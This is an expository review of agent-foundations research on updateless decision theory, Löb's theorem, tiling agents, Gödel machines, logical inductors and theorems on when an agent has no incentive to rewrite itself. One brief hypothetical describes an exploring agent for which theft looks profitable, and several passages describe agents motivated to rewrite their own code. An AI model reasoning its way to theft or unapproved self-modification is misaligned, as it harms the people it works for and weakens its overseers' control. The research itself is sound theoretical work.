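Wyeth argues in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* that there is still reason to build agents that update, even if they would want to stop updating as soon as they can, because an agent should learn about its actual world before it fixes its policy. An ordinary Bayesian agent can correct poor initial beliefs as evidence arrives, but an updateless agent keeps using its initial beliefs to judge its policies, so a bad prior can harm it forever.

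Version B of counterfactual mugging shows the problem. Suppose the coin has two heads and the agent's designers know it. The agent sees a hundred heads in a row but still pays $10, because its prior gave tails an even chance. If the mugger made the same offer every day, the agent would lose $3,650 a year for prizes that no one will receive. Wyeth compares such payments to a tax that benefits universes the designers know they don't live in.

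It is also unclear how far back the agent should go in choosing its prior. Someone might have predicted its behaviour before deciding whether to create it, which seems to be a reason for it to use beliefs from before it existed. But those beliefs would include nothing about the world except what pure reasoning could reveal. UDT, as Dai proposed it, also goes back to the agent's earlier beliefs about mathematics. Wyeth objects that an agent could then follow a stupid strategy forever because it had once been wrong about a mathematical fact.

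Wyeth's alternative is to use EDT to choose a policy given everything the agent currently knows. If this agent hears about Omega's offer before the coin lands, it commits to paying. If it first hears of the offer when it already knows that the coin landed heads, it refuses. It should do well in the Newcomb-like problems it anticipates, and Wyeth thinks it is reasonable to ask only that.

This alternative has a similar weakness. An agent that is free to rewrite itself might do so in its first moments, when it knows almost nothing. It would help a little if the agent had to do some mathematics before it saw any reason to commit. Wyeth also suggests not letting a new agent modify itself unless its designers can undo the changes and restart it. Even then, the agent may go through a series of increasingly obscure rewrites and end up with a policy that is hard to understand.

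Defenders of UDT reply that it does not stop an agent from learning. A policy can make the agent's actions depend on what it observes, and under most priors the best policy will usually do so. This is a good reply to the charge that updateless agents ignore information, but it doesn't fully answer Wyeth, because the prior still determines which information the agent acts on. Demski and colleagues acknowledge the problem for agents with limited computing power, since such an agent's early beliefs may be almost arbitrary when it has not had time to think. They want the agent to behave as in Version A whenever that is advantageous, but have not yet found conditions that guarantee it. Wyeth allows that a carefully chosen prior might solve the problem if it made nearly all commitments look bad until the agent was well informed.

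### Updating on some things but not others

One compromise between updating on everything and updating on nothing is to take the agent's beliefs at some recent date as the prior and be updateless only about what it learns afterwards. The agent keeps what it has already learned about its world and still gains from commitments about the future. But it loses the benefits of commitments it would have made earlier, so it would pay in retro blackmail if the researcher had copied its program before that date.

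Another option is to update on the results of calculations but not on observations. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of π instead of a coin, asking for $10 if the digit is even and paying $100 if it is odd. An agent that updates this way pays when Omega uses a coin, but refuses to pay in the π version once it has worked out that the digit is even. It loses some money in problems like this, but it never has a reason to avoid thinking. Critics doubt that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, and worry that other agents could exploit a policy that depends on what the agent works out.

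An agent could also think for a limited time and then commit to a policy for responding to everything it learns or calculates later. It may choose badly if it thinks too briefly, but if it thinks for too long, it may learn facts that make it unwilling to commit.

The risk of committing too early is greatest when several agents are involved. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose a driver gets 3 for going straight while the other swerves, 1 for swerving while the other goes straight, 2 if both swerve, and −10 if they crash. A driver that waits to see what the other does gets only 1 if the other knows this and commits to going straight. If a driver initially thinks the other will swerve with probability 0.95, immediately committing to going straight has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 10 = 2.35. But if both drivers start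 with this belief and commit before learning more, they crash. Both would have benefited from knowing what the other believed, even though they had a reason not to find out.

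## What an agent can prove about itself and its successors

An agent can guard against bad changes to its own code by making a change only after proving that it is an improvement. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that follows this rule. But mathematical logic limits what such a program can prove about itself, and those limits affect both its individual choices and the successors it can approve.

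### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with one program that acts on the environment and another that searches for proofs. The search uses axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and the utility function, which includes the cost of computing. It looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

utility of making this rewrite now > utility of continuing with the present code

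When the machine finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The proof that justifies taking the first provable improvement also shows that the rewrite is better than waiting. This is because the alternative, "continuing with the present code", includes continuing to search and making any better rewrite that turns up later. Schmidhuber calls such a change "globally optimal", assuming that the axioms are consistent. The argument needs a stronger condition, that the axioms prove only true statements. A consistent system can contain the false axiom that a certain program will eventually stop, if the other axioms cannot prove that it runs forever.

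The machine only has to prove which of the two utilities is higher, without calculating either. Suppose it begins with a long preparation phase that earns nothing, in an environment where pressing a lever earns the maximum reward at every step. A short proof may show that it should stop preparing and press the lever, because no later discovery could earn more.

The Gödel machine ignores any improvement that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber does not think this should worry us, since humans cannot do much without a proof either. But engineers often adopt changes based on tests. Many rewrites also depend on the machine's own proofs being reliable, which the machine cannot prove.

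### Löb's theorem

Write □P for "P is provable" in some formal system. Ideally the system could prove □P → P for every statement P, meaning "if P is provable, then P is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system containing basic arithmetic can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway:

if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P

The system can prove this fact about itself too, which in symbols is □(□P → P) → □P.

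Let P be the statement 0 = 1. Then □P → P means that no contradiction is provable, and a system that proved this implication would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself and means "if L is provable, then P". The proof assumes that the system proves □P → P.

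1. If L is provable, the system can check the proof, so it also proves that L is provable.
2. From L and the provability of L, it proves P. So □L → □P.
3. Together with □P → P, this gives □L → P.
4. Line 3 is exactly what L states, so the system has proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and the system can prove that it is. By line 3, the system proves P.

### Taking the $5

Demski and Garrabrant use the *five-and-ten problem* to show how this theorem can spoil a single choice. An agent may take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about the money. It knows its own program and the program of its very simple universe, which pays out whichever bill it takes. It spends a fixed time searching for a proof of a statement of the form

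"if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y"

where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

With enough time to search, the agent always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof short enough for the agent to find.
2. The agent then finds a proof with x greater than y, so it takes the $5.
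3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only the two programs and elementary logic, so the agent's own system can prove □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

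Each of these lines is correct and P is true, but the agent is wrong to use P as a guide to action. The agent needs to know what it would get if it took the $10, but the second half of P is true only because it doesn't take the $10. More thinking will not help, because it only confirms P. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof *spurious*.

The agent could search for proofs about what each action yields, shortest first, and take the better action. It then takes the $10, because the genuine proofs are very short. But if the universe runs a more complicated program that provably does the same thing, the genuine proofs get longer while the spurious ones barely lengthen, so the agent may find a spurious one first.

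Uncertainty often doesn't help either, because an agent that is 95 per cent sure it faces this problem can apply the same reasoning to the case where it does. Keeping every action's probability positive is also not enough, as the earlier example of the agent that goes left showed.

The agent could instead explore by taking each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. It would then find out what the $10 is worth, but it would learn only what happens when an action comes as a surprise. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. The interviewer may not foresee a random theft, or may excuse it as a one-off. Stealing can therefore look profitable to an agent that explores, even though the interviewer would not hire an agent with a policy of stealing.

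Another remedy is the *chicken rule*, under which an agent that proves it will take one action takes a different one. The universe's program gives an easy proof that taking the $10 yields $10. Combined with the second half of P, this proves that the agent does not take the $10, so a spurious proof leads to a proof of what the agent will do. Under the chicken rule the agent would do the opposite, so if its system proves only true statements, neither proof can exist. The agent finds only proofs that are not spurious and takes the $10.

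In the comments on *Decision Theory* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), a forum version of the essay, Garrabrant points out a weakness in the rule. A program that searches for proofs haphazardly might miss "I take the $5" but find "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2", which could complete the loop without triggering the rule. Another commenter suggests that the agent always keep a tiny chance of acting otherwise and disregard any proof to the contrary. Garrabrant replies with a case in which a twin runs the same program and both get nothing if they choose differently. The agent could then prove that its twin takes the $5, making the $10 look worthless, and a rule about proofs of the agent's own action would not catch this. The commenter answers that the twin has the same tiny chance of acting otherwise, so that proof would fail too.

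### Approving a successor

Löb's theorem also affects choices between successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar agents in turn. A feature *tiles* if an agent does not want to change it in its successors, so that it repeats like the pattern on a tiled floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that the most straightforward way of building such agents fails, a difficulty they call the *Löbian obstacle*.

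*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) uses a simplified version of Orseau and Ring's model. The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it does not fully trust. This component may suggest another action, with a proof in some formal system T that the action has at least as much expected utility as the default. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and the default otherwise.

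Suppose a robot's default is to stand still, which is worth 0.5 whatever happens. The clever component suggests doubling the robot's memory. The robot would then follow the same rule, with the same system T. The argument for the change seems simple. Whatever the successor observes, it will either stand still or take an action that T proves is worth at least 0.5, so it will do at least as well as standing still.

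The last step assumes that whatever T proves about the action is true. To make this argument in T, the robot would need T to prove □φ → φ for each statement φ of the form "this action is worth at least 0.5". By Löb's theorem, T can prove these implications only if it already proves every such φ, including "knocking down the wall is worth at least 0.5". The designers trusted the first robot because they believed T's theorems, but the robot cannot use the same argument to justify its successor.

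The obstacle also arises for a robot that leaves its program alone, because its successor is an exact copy of itself. According to Fallenstein and Soares, this is a problem for Gödel machines, which must prove that a rewrite is strictly better than continuing with their present code. A Gödel machine cannot rule out that its axioms are inconsistent, in which case its present code could "prove" anything and might happen to adopt the best possible policy. It therefore has no general way to prove that a rewrite is better. The problem does not arise in the lever example because no policy can earn more than the maximum.

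An agent can still approve a successor if it can work out exactly what the successor will do and check each action, but this defeats much of the purpose of building a more capable successor. According to *Vingean Reflection*, a report on open problems from a MIRI workshop, any agent with limited computing power must be able to act without fully planning its later actions. An agent using backward induction can't do this, because it settles every later choice before the first one.

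Everitt, Filan and their co-authors prove that realistic agents choose good successors. This does not conflict with any of the above, because the Löbian obstacle concerns what an agent itself can prove, whereas they reason about agents from the outside and assume that those agents optimize perfectly.

### Putting it off forever

The agent and its successors can't avoid the obstacle by using a system with an added axiom that whatever the system proves is true, including anything it proves with the axiom's help. By Löb's theorem, such a system is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show how it could lead to a bad decision without anyone noticing the contradiction.

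In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed later. Since it trusts its own proofs, it concludes that the button will get pressed either way, and waits. At every later step it reasons the same way, so it never presses the button.

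An agent without the extra axiom cannot prove that waiting is safe, so it presses the button immediately if that is its default. In this case the Löbian obstacle protects the agent, and a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

The paradox requires an unlimited number of steps. If the agent has only ten, then at the tenth it has no successor to rely on, so waiting is worth 0 and pressing is worth 1, and it presses. Waiting at the ninth step is then harmless, because the agent will press the button at the tenth. In a one-step model the first step is also the last, so the agent presses immediately. Fallenstein and Soares's formal version has only one observation and one action, but it still implies an endless sequence of steps, because it defines the value of waiting as the value of whatever the agent chooses when it faces the same choice again.

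The utility function matters too. This agent loses no utility by delaying one more step, but it loses all of it by delaying forever. If its utility fell by a tenth with each step of delay, pressing now would be worth 1 and pressing at the next step only 0.9, so no sound proof could show that waiting was just as good.

Some researchers find the paradox hard to take seriously because many methods of reasoning fail when time is infinite, and no real agent has infinite time. One reply is that people see at once that the agent has to press the button at some particular step, so the formal system fails to capture human reasoning. Discounting also does not suit some goals. Someone who wants civilization to last indefinitely may not regard any finite period as almost as good.

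### Chains of weaker trust

A simple way to avoid both problems is to give each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because T₇ includes the axioms that whatever T₆ proves is true. But after seven such steps the agent has only T₀ and cannot justify another successor in this way, and starting with a higher system such as T₁₀₀₀ only delays this. For example, a button-pressing agent that starts with T₇ could wait seven times and would have to press at the eighth step.

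In 2013 Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems that avoids this limit. Each system proves only true statements, and an agent using one system can trust a successor that uses the next, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. This trust covers only statements that a checkable condition holds at every time, such as "for every t, the AI does not destroy the world up to time t". The agent cannot trust a successor to press the button, because "the button gets pressed at some time" does not have this form.

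Discounted utility fits this restriction. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards of at most 1 per step, all rewards after the first 50 steps are together worth at most 0.9^50 × 10, or about 0.05. An agent can therefore replace a claim about an infinite future with a list of claims about finite periods, each with a known bound on the value of the remaining steps.

*Vingean Reflection* compares several other designs. In *Marcello's Waterfall*, named after Herreshoff, each agent trusts the next without limit, and the agents procrastinate. A modified version, the *Consistency Waterfall*, avoids both problems but still requires the agent to change itself at every step. Under *Model Polymorphism*, an agent can trust an exact copy of itself, but only about part of its goals.

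| Design | Successors it can approve | The button | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, no self-trust | None by this argument | Pressed at once | Cannot approve even an exact copy |
| One system, full self-trust | Unlimited | Never pressed | Inconsistent |
| Descending chain from T₇ | Seven in a row | Pressed by step 8 | Runs out |
| Marcello's Waterfall | Unlimited | May never be pressed | Procrastinates |
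| Fallenstein's sequence | Unlimited | Pressed at once | Trusts successors only on some kinds of statement |
| Model Polymorphism | Unlimited | Pressed | Trusts copies only about part of its goals |

The designs that avoid both problems still fail in ordinary situations. Suppose an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and reads it a week later. The agent knows it must have proved the theorem, but because of Löb's theorem it cannot conclude that what it wrote is true. The mathematician Nik Weaver suggested letting the agent act on "it is provable that φ" as if it were φ. This solves the notebook problem but not the original obstacle.

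An agent may also see an exact copy of itself make a decision in an identical situation. Copying that decision would save time, but none of these agents can trust it. One commenter thinks they are right not to, because an agent that trusted such evidence would take any action a reliable predictor said it was about to take, inferring that the action must be safe. The report therefore limits the problem to copies that made the decision themselves.

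A third difficulty is that an agent with a strict safety rule may want to destroy itself because it cannot prove that it will be safe later. Waterfall agents avoid this by creating slightly modified successors, but they then want to rewrite themselves every time they examine their own code.

### Probability instead of proof

Löb's theorem concerns proof and need not hold for an agent that only assigns probabilities, an observation Demski and colleagues credit to Stuart Armstrong. If we replace "L is provable" with "L has a probability of at least 0.9", the first line of Löb's proof requires any system that gives L this probability to be certain that it does. But systems of this kind know their own probabilities only to within a small error, so they can be certain only that L's probability is at least, say, 0.8999. The error can be as small as one likes but never zero, and any nonzero error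 blocks the proof.

The theorem's conclusion also fails. Suppose the system is certain that it gives "0 = 1 is false" a probability of at least 0.99, and that the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1. It is then certain that it gives "0 = 1" a probability below 0.9. Since a conditional with a false first part is true, the system accepts "if 0 = 1 has a probability of at least 0.9, then 0 = 1". If Löb's theorem applied, the system would have to accept 0 = 1, which it correctly rejects.

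In 2013 Paul Christiano and others showed that beliefs of this kind are possible. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the forum post that announced the result, said that removing the Löbian obstacle would also require a version that a computer could run and a demonstration of a self-modifying agent using it. Christiano's system also turned out to have a version of the procrastination paradox, which suggests that the paradox comes from trusting one's successors too much and not from using formal proofs.

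Such a system can also trust itself only to a limited extent. It can be certain that its probabilities are coherent, and an outside observer can verify that its beliefs about those probabilities are accurate. But *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* presents a proof that the system must give probability zero to the combination of its own coherence and one such accuracy principle stated in its own language.

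Armstrong's observation removes an obstacle but does not show that any agent tiles. Demski and colleagues prove tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility under UDT.

### Logical inductors

Another approach uses *logical inductors*, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as they compute. A logical inductor sets its probabilities like prices in a betting market, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. If it cannot yet work out a distant digit of π, it learns to give each possible value a probability of about 10 per cent. It also learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones, and an agent needs this kind of trust in its successors.

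Sam Eisenstat proved a tiling result for agents that use a logical inductor. The agent chooses 0 or 1 at every step, and a known formula gives the utility of each infinite sequence of choices. A long enough run of early choices must determine the utility to within any desired margin, as happens with discounting. Later choices therefore matter less and less, so the proof rescales utility at each step so that the differences between actions remain detectable. The agent takes whichever action has the higher expected rescaled utility.

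Suppose the agent could let another efficient algorithm make its next k choices. Eisenstat's theorem states that, for any fixed k, the gain the agent expects from this approaches zero or less over time, so in the long run it has no incentive to hand over control.

The proof is by induction on the number of choices the agent lets B make. The agent sees no gain in letting B make one choice, because it already takes the action it considers best. If the agent will see no gain at the next step in letting B make k choices, and it trusts its future beliefs, then it sees no gain now in letting B make k + 1. The argument also assumes that the agent expects the same utility from "whatever I choose" as from the particular action it will in fact choose, even if several of its past actions had been different.

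Some environments violate that assumption. Suppose an environment simulates an agent that has two actions, gives a reward of 0 for the action the agent will take, and would give 1 for the other. The agent learns to expect 0 from whatever it chooses, but it cannot predict its choice, so it expects 0.5 from each particular action. More generally, an agent gets little evidence about actions it never takes, and these often include rewriting its own code.

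The number of steps, k, must also stay fixed. Each step of trust depends on another approximate equality among the agent's beliefs, and each equality may take time to become accurate. If k grew with time, the agent would keep needing new equalities before the earlier ones had become accurate. Such an agent would believe that continuing at every step leads to its goal, but it would not be sure that it will continue at every step.

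Because the formula depends only on the agent's actions, the agent can calculate what a different choice would have earned, so it learns to take the $10 in the five-and-ten problem. But the formula cannot represent a predictor whose forecast changes with the choice, so in Newcomb's problem the agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent would.

The result also covers only algorithms whose choices the agent can calculate in advance. It does not apply if B's choices depend on the inductor's own future probabilities, and it may fail if B merely observes the environment, because simulating the environment could take too much computation. The agent therefore learns to prefer its own choices to those of simpler algorithms, but the theorem gives it no way to evaluate a successor that is as capable as the agent itself.

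## Self-modifying actions in a model without time

Demski and colleagues prove three theorems, which they call mathematical sketches, about when an agent that follows UDT has no incentive to rewrite itself. The agent maximizes expected utility instead of searching for proofs, so the Löbian obstacle does not apply to it.

Trust here is a relation between *agent-moments*, where an agent-moment is an agent at the point of making one decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Trust is relative to a particular set of possible modifications. The two agent-moments can belong to different agents, such as a person and a machine that the person could alter. An agent tiles if its earlier agent-moments trust its later ones.

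### Working out the effective policy

The model has a set of observations, each with its own list of available actions. A policy picks one action for each observation, and anything the agent remembers counts as part of the observation. Some actions are self-modifying, and each of these comes with two things:

- a list of the responses it overwrites, written as pairs of an observation and an action
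- a *look-alike* action, which appears identical from outside but changes nothing

For example, if a robot can rewire itself with a soldering iron, the look-alike action is pretending to solder so convincingly that no onlooker could tell.

To find the behavior a policy produces, one replaces a self-modifying action with its look-alike and writes in the responses that the action would have forced, repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain. The result is the *effective policy*.

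Suppose a robot will come to a workbench, the door of an irradiated room and the door of a safe room. At the workbench it can solder, pretend to solder or leave its circuits alone. It can enter the irradiated room or stay out, and in the safe room it can clean or rest. Soldering overwrites one response, so the robot must stay out of the irradiated room. Entering that room lowers utility by 3, cleaning the safe room raises it by 2, and the time spent soldering or pretending lowers it by 0.1.

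If the robot's policy is to solder, enter and clean, the procedure takes one step. "Solder" becomes "pretend", "enter" becomes "stay out", and "clean" stays the same.

| Policy | Effective policy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Solder, enter, clean | Pretend, stay out, clean | 1.9 |
| Solder, stay out, clean | Pretend, stay out, clean | 1.9 |
| Pretend, stay out, clean | The same | 1.9 |
| Pretend, enter, clean | The same | −1.1 |
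| Leave alone, stay out, clean | The same | 2 |

Four of the robot's twelve policies involve soldering. Those four produce only two effective policies, because soldering determines what the robot does at the irradiated room.

In this model, the changes a self-modifying action makes to the policy cannot depend on what the policy currently is. For example, no action can implement "Do the opposite of whatever I would have done at the irradiated room." Demski and colleagues regard the list of overwritten responses as a simplification, since a real agent would edit its source code, and its responses would change as a result.

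### How time comes back in

This procedure doesn't specify whether the robot reaches the workbench before or after the irradiated room. Demski and colleagues leave out time and causation because UDT does too. But they require every policy to have exactly one effective policy, which rules out some decision problems.

One kind contains loops. Suppose rewiring itself at the workbench forces the robot to rewire itself at the charging station, and vice versa. Eliminating either action restores the other, so the procedure never ends.

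Another kind of problem contains conflicting self-modifications. If the robot can rewire itself on Monday to stay out of the irradiated room on Wednesday, and rewire itself on Tuesday to enter it, the effective policy depends on which action one eliminates last. In reality, Tuesday's rewiring would override Monday's. The model can't express this because it has no dates, so it has to exclude such problems.

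An early modification that cancels a later one causes the same trouble. Suppose Monday's rewiring stops the robot from soldering on Tuesday, and soldering on Tuesday would change what the robot does on Wednesday. Eliminating Monday's action first leaves Wednesday's response as it was, but eliminating Tuesday's action first changes it.

Demski and colleagues say that these restrictions impose a notion of time or causality, so that an agent cannot change an action it took in the past. The restrictions alone do not quite achieve this. If a single evening action overwrites the robot's response from that morning, there is no loop or conflict, and the effective policy is well defined. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets up the decision problem has to leave such actions out, and they are not convinced that their approach is the best one.

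### Choosing the whole policy

The example of the billionaire who pays agents to delete UDT showed why a tiling theorem needs a fairness assumption. Demski and colleagues consider it fair to punish an agent for walking east, since it could walk another way, but unfair to punish it for being written in C++ instead of Python. Their first assumption, *policy fairness*, is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility.

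Under this assumption, UDT 1.1, which chooses all its responses together, never strictly prefers a policy that contains a self-modifying action. The effective policy of any self-modifying policy contains no self-modification, so it is its own effective policy. Since both policies have the same effective policy, fairness gives them the same expected utility. The agent therefore always has an equally good policy that does not modify its program. In the robot's case, soldering and then planning to enter is worth 1.9, and so is pretending to solder and staying out.

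The conclusion here depends entirely on policy fairness. An effective policy contains a response to every observation, including those the agent never makes. Under policy fairness, a predictor may therefore react to what the agent would have done, so counterfactual mugging counts as fair.

Newcomb's problem is not fair if the predictor reads only part of the agent's program. Suppose the predictor reads the agent's response to the boxes at 6 o'clock, and the agent can overwrite that response at 7. A policy of taking one box, combined with a rewrite that forces the agent to take both, fools the predictor and earns $1,001,000. The effective policy, which takes both boxes without any rewriting, earns only $1,000. The best policy without self-modification earns $1,000,000, so a UDT 1.1 agent would rewrite itself. If the predictor worked out everything the agent would do, including the rewrite,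 it would not be fooled and the problem would be fair.

Policy fairness also excludes some everyday reasons for rewriting a program, such as making it faster or reducing its power use, because a look-alike action would not bring those benefits.

In the later essay *Coherent Care*, Demski includes a fairness condition in the definition of a decision problem. The problem can query the agent's decision procedure for its action in any situation, any number of times, but it cannot read the procedure's source code.

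Demski and colleagues do not find their first theorem very satisfying. A single calculation settles every response, so the agent at one decision point never has to trust the agent at another. Rerunning the calculation at each point would not change this, because the agent would only repeat work it had already done.

They want a theorem that satisfies the *Vingean principle*, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed in their work on tiling. Under this principle, a tiling result must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do and so has to base its trust on more abstract reasoning about what the successor is like. For example, someone who asks a chess champion to take over a game cannot predict the champion's moves, but knows that the champion is trying to win and plays well.

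### Choosing one response at a time

UDT 1.0 suits this purpose better, because it judges each response while uncertain about the others. But UDT 1.0 can give an agent a good reason to rewrite itself. In the button problem described earlier, an agent presses a red or green button twice, and gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent can also, on the first press, press green and rewrite itself so that it must press green again. The look-alike of this action is an ordinary press of the green button.

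The self-modifying press is worth $10. An ordinary green press is worth 10g dollars, where g is the probability that the agent will press green the second time if it does not force itself to. If g is 0.9, the self-modifying press is worth $1 more. The agent therefore modifies itself unless it is certain that it will press green anyway.

The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called *policy coordination*. It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the one the agent follows, then each response in that policy, judged separately, must look at least as good as the agent's response to the same observation. The button problem violates this condition. Pressing green twice without rewriting is worth $10, as much as the policy that uses the rewrite, but the first green press, judged separately, looks worse than the self-modifying action.

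Under policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose that it does at some observation, and so takes that action. By fairness, the effective policy is as good as the actual one. By coordination, UDT 1.0 must then rate the look-alike at least as highly as the self-modifying action, which contradicts the strict preference.

This proof depends mainly on coordination, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. According to Demski and colleagues, the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good, not because of how it decides.

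### Trusting a rule without knowing its output

For the third theorem, the agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0 but need not know what it will do. Consider a self-modifying action at one observation, "here", that overwrites the response to another, "there". The theorem has five assumptions:

- *Limited self-modification*: each self-modifying action overwrites exactly one response, which is not its own, and the response it forces is not self-modifying.
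- *Fine-grained fairness*: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its look-alike here combined with the forced response there.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: an *argmax* is the option with the highest value. The agent's best action here, combined with "whichever response there belongs to the best pair", must seem worth at least as much as the best pair.
- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that the response that looks best there by itself also belongs to the best pair.
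- *Knowledge of the decision procedure*: the agent is certain that it will take whichever action looks best by the UDT 1.0 rule.

The proof compares the self-modifying action with the best action that modifies nothing.

1. By fine-grained fairness, the self-modifying action is worth as much as its look-alike here with the forced response there.
2. This cannot exceed the value of the best pair, made up of a non-modifying action here and any response there.
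3. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best non-modifying action here, given that the agent will respond there with whatever the best pair contains.
4. By action coordination, that response is also whatever looks best there by itself.
5. The agent already knows that it will choose whatever looks best there, so this condition adds nothing. What remains is the value of the best non-modifying action here.

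The self-modifying action is therefore worth no more than that action. The agent concludes this from what it knows about its rule, without working out what it will do there, as the Vingean principle requires.

The button problem shows what the last three assumptions contribute. Suppose that on each occasion the agent thinks the other press will be green with probability 0.2. Red then looks best both times, although the best pair is two greens, so action coordination fails. If the probability is 0.9, green looks best on both occasions, but the agent would still pay up to a dollar to force the second press to be green. It must doubt either that it will follow its rule or that the rule will tell it to press green. Knowledge of the decision procedure removes the first doubt, and faith in joint argmax removes the second.

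Faith in joint argmax is the most demanding of the five. Suppose that an agent's prior beliefs imply an expected utility of 6 for going left at a fork and 5 for going right. These beliefs do not include the result of comparing the two figures, and they give a probability of only 0.7 that the agent will find left better. If it leaves the choice open, it expects

0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 5 = 5.7

It would therefore rather rewrite itself now to go left, which is worth 6. The assumption holds only if the agent expects at least 6 from a choice it has not yet made. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and they call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The previous section's proof that agents using logical inductors tile relies on a similar match between the value of "whatever I choose" and the value of the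 particular action.

The assumption sets only a lower limit. An agent that expected 7 from its choice at the fork would satisfy it too, so the theorem also covers agents that trust themselves more than they should.

An appendix proves the result from a different pair of assumptions, though Demski and colleagues prefer the version above. One of the appendix's assumptions is that learning the response to one observation never changes which response is best for another. The button problem violates this whatever the agent believes, because an agent that knew the other press was red would press red.

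### Limits of the third theorem

Every modification in this model is certain to work. If soldering succeeded only nine times in ten, the robot would end up with one of two sets of responses, so its policy would not determine a single effective policy. Abram Demski's note *Understanding Trust: Project Update* describes a second paper, *Communication & Trust*, which drops the separate class of self-modifying actions. Instead, the agent believes that every action has some chance of disrupting its own computation. Demski (2025) says in notes on that paper's origins that Scott Garrabrant had suggested improving the theorems by letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate.

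Limiting the agent to overwriting one response also matters, because an agent can have no use for any single change and still want to make two at once. Suppose there are three presses instead of two, with $10 for three greens, $5 for three reds and nothing otherwise, and the agent is almost certain that it will press red each time. If it presses green and forces one of the other presses to be green, it gets nothing, because the third would still be red. If it presses green and forces both of the others to be green, it gets $10 instead of $5.

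This can happen even when the agent's beliefs are correct. The agent expects to press red and does, so it predicts its own behaviour correctly. *Coherent Care* calls a decision problem *calibrated* when the agent's beliefs match what happens in it. This example shows that calibration doesn't ensure tiling.

Demski and colleagues expect that a better theorem could allow much larger changes, but not unlimited ones if the agent has to learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to infinitely many of its responses was a good idea, because it never sees all the consequences.

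The theorem also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations. Christiano's work on probabilistic self-reference handles these consistently, but no computer could run that system. The agent also needs a defined value for actions it never takes. Occasional random actions would provide one, but *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* points out that they break a tiling argument of this kind, because the later agent no longer always does what it considers best.

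Demski and colleagues hope to combine UDT with logical inductors. Such an agent's knowledge changes as it thinks, even without new observations, so its whole state of belief has to take the place of an observation. This is a problem because a logical inductor gives probabilities to only finitely many statements at any time, and a statement listing all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those statements. Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for beliefs about such long statements. The mathematician Martín Soto has suggested another rule, under which an agent that believes something about all cases should also believe it about each case, however long the description of that case. Demski and colleagues conjecture that some version of these rules would give a more realistic theorem for UDT 1.0, but they have not proved one.

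### An attempt to replace faith with learning

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to derive the most demanding assumption from the agent's experience. The paper is unsigned and undated, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025 and was online by June 2026. It is self-published on the personal website of Ed, a doctoral student in mathematics who works on AI alignment and quantitative finance. Ed is probably Eduard Kapelko, because the site lists a paper on cyclic ablation among its owner's projects, and Kapelko (2025) tested that technique on a small language model in *Cyclic Ablation*.

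The paper first shows that the third theorem still holds approximately when faith in joint argmax holds only approximately. If the agent undervalues its own later choice by at most ε, it prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε. The error does not grow because the proof uses faith in joint argmax only once and its other steps are exact. At the fork described above, ε is 0.3, and the agent estimates that it would gain 0.3 by rewriting itself.

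The next step is to show that the error shrinks as the agent faces the same choice over many rounds. The agent tests hypotheses, each of which specifies a pair of responses and predicts the reward. If a hypothesis's predictions prove accurate, the agent must eventually value its own choices at least as highly as the predicted reward. Its average loss per round then tends to zero. If the best pair earns at least 0.5 more than any other, an average loss of 0.01 means the agent chooses wrongly in at most 2 per cent of rounds.

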